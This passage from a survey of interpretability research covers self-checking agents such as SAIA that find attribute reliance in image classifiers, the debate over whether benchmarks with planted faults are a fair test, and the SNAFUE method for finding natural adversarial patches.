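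These corrections begin after someone has identified the cue or, for CFKD, hired an expert who can recognise a misleading change. The results therefore support using explanations to repair a network more than to discover its faults.

### Agents that test their own hypotheses

Most of these studies were limited by the need for a person to look at pictures and guess. In an automated interpretability agent, a language model that can also process images and write code does this job. MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent from 2024, was an influential early version. It proposes what a unit responds to, generates or edits images to test the idea, reads the resulting activations and revises its description.

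*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) added a check at the end. After its agent, SAIA, reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of images, one that should score high if the conclusion is right and one that should score low. If the subject model's scores don't separate the sets clearly enough, the agent looks at the exceptions and starts again. In one example, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by an educational setting, but the highest-scoring images showed a child playing with the bear, so it changed its hypothesis.

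To test the agent, the team built 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for some attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the attribute is missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools, and better than the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so checking a conclusion was more useful than making more attempts. When GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true fault, it preferred SAIA's to those of each alternative about 60% of the time for strong reliances, a modest lead over the 50% that would mean no difference.

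The results for two-part faults are easier to interpret, although only ten models had such faults. Five gave a full score only if both attributes were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA named both attributes for four of them. For the other five, one of the two was enough. SAIA named both for just one of these models, probably because it stopped searching once it found an attribute that worked. The MAIA-style agent never named both. A developer who used such an agent to remove a shortcut could easily leave a second one in place.

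Most runs took two to four rounds of hypothesis and checking, with a limit of ten. That is manageable for a single class, but the total grows quickly for hidden units. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label the concepts inside a classifier and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds. At that limit, a layer with 512 channels could take 12,800 rounds, so a tool should send the agent only the channels that attribution has picked out.

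SAIA ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which far stronger models have since replaced, so a current agent would probably do better. Li and colleagues also describe two limits that a better language model may not remove. The agent can test only what an image generator can draw, which is a problem for rare subjects. It also did worse when the feature a model relied on contradicted common associations, as with an apron detector that responds more strongly to men, perhaps because the language model had learned the same associations. Both limits would make the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays difficult to find.

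The agent also found reliances that nobody had planted. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. It then confirmed on generated images that the scores changed as it predicted. SAIA saw only the models' scores and had no access to channels or gradients, so these findings support automated output tests at least as much as they support interpretability.

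### Are planted faults a fair test?

Casper and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability methods by whether they help people do something useful, such as finding a bug, and whether they are competitive with other approaches. They point out that these methods have uncovered few previously unknown bugs, considering how many methods exist. Without a task that has a right answer, researchers tend to judge a method by whether its pictures look convincing, but the edge detector's performance shows that a convincing picture can mean little.

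The main objection is that a planted fault may not resemble a natural one. Training on a deliberate trigger usually creates a very strong association, so the fault may be much easier to find. The trigger also stands out from everything else the network has learned about the class, because forks have no ordinary connection with cicadas. A natural shortcut, such as using grass to recognize cows, is mixed up with legitimate evidence. Casper and colleagues concede that real debugging may be much harder, and the competition report calls such benchmarks "a basic sanity check".

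If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a method that misses them has a serious problem, but finding them doesn't show that it would find natural faults. Planted faults can also be harder to find in ways that matter little in practice. Few developers will need to discover that a network reacts to images in the style of jelly beans, so failing to find the style triggers is weaker evidence against a method than failing to find the patches. Casper and colleagues likewise say it isn't clear how strongly a poor result on their benchmark should count against a tool.

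Faults that come from the data avoid part of this objection. Follicle size is a real confounder, and SpRAy's labels for it were mediocre. SNAFUE, one of Casper and colleagues' own methods, did well on a ResNet-18 with no planted faults. It looks for ordinary images that change a network's label for a photograph when pasted onto it. With no human guidance, it found working patches for all nine of the published examples Casper's team knew of, including those that Carter's team had found with activation atlases. It also found new ones. For example, adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope could change the label to "carton", probably because the training photographs show cats sitting in boxes.

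In a wider search over 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9% of SNAFUE's patches, which show unrelated objects, changed the label to the intended class at least half the time. For patches cut from photographs of the intended class, the figure was 10.4%.

SNAFUE also gives a rough idea of what access to a network's interior adds to an output test. There were 265,457 candidate patches and 50 photographs for each class, so trying every patch on every photograph would take more than 13 million runs for one pair of classes. SNAFUE first makes ten synthetic patches that produce the intended label, which takes about 20,000 training passes. It then tries only the 300 ordinary patches whose embeddings are most similar to those of the synthetic patches, which takes 15,000 runs. Computing the embeddings takes one run per candidate, but the tool can reuse them for every pair. A patch is still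 tested by its effect on the network's output, but the embeddings make the search short enough to be practical.
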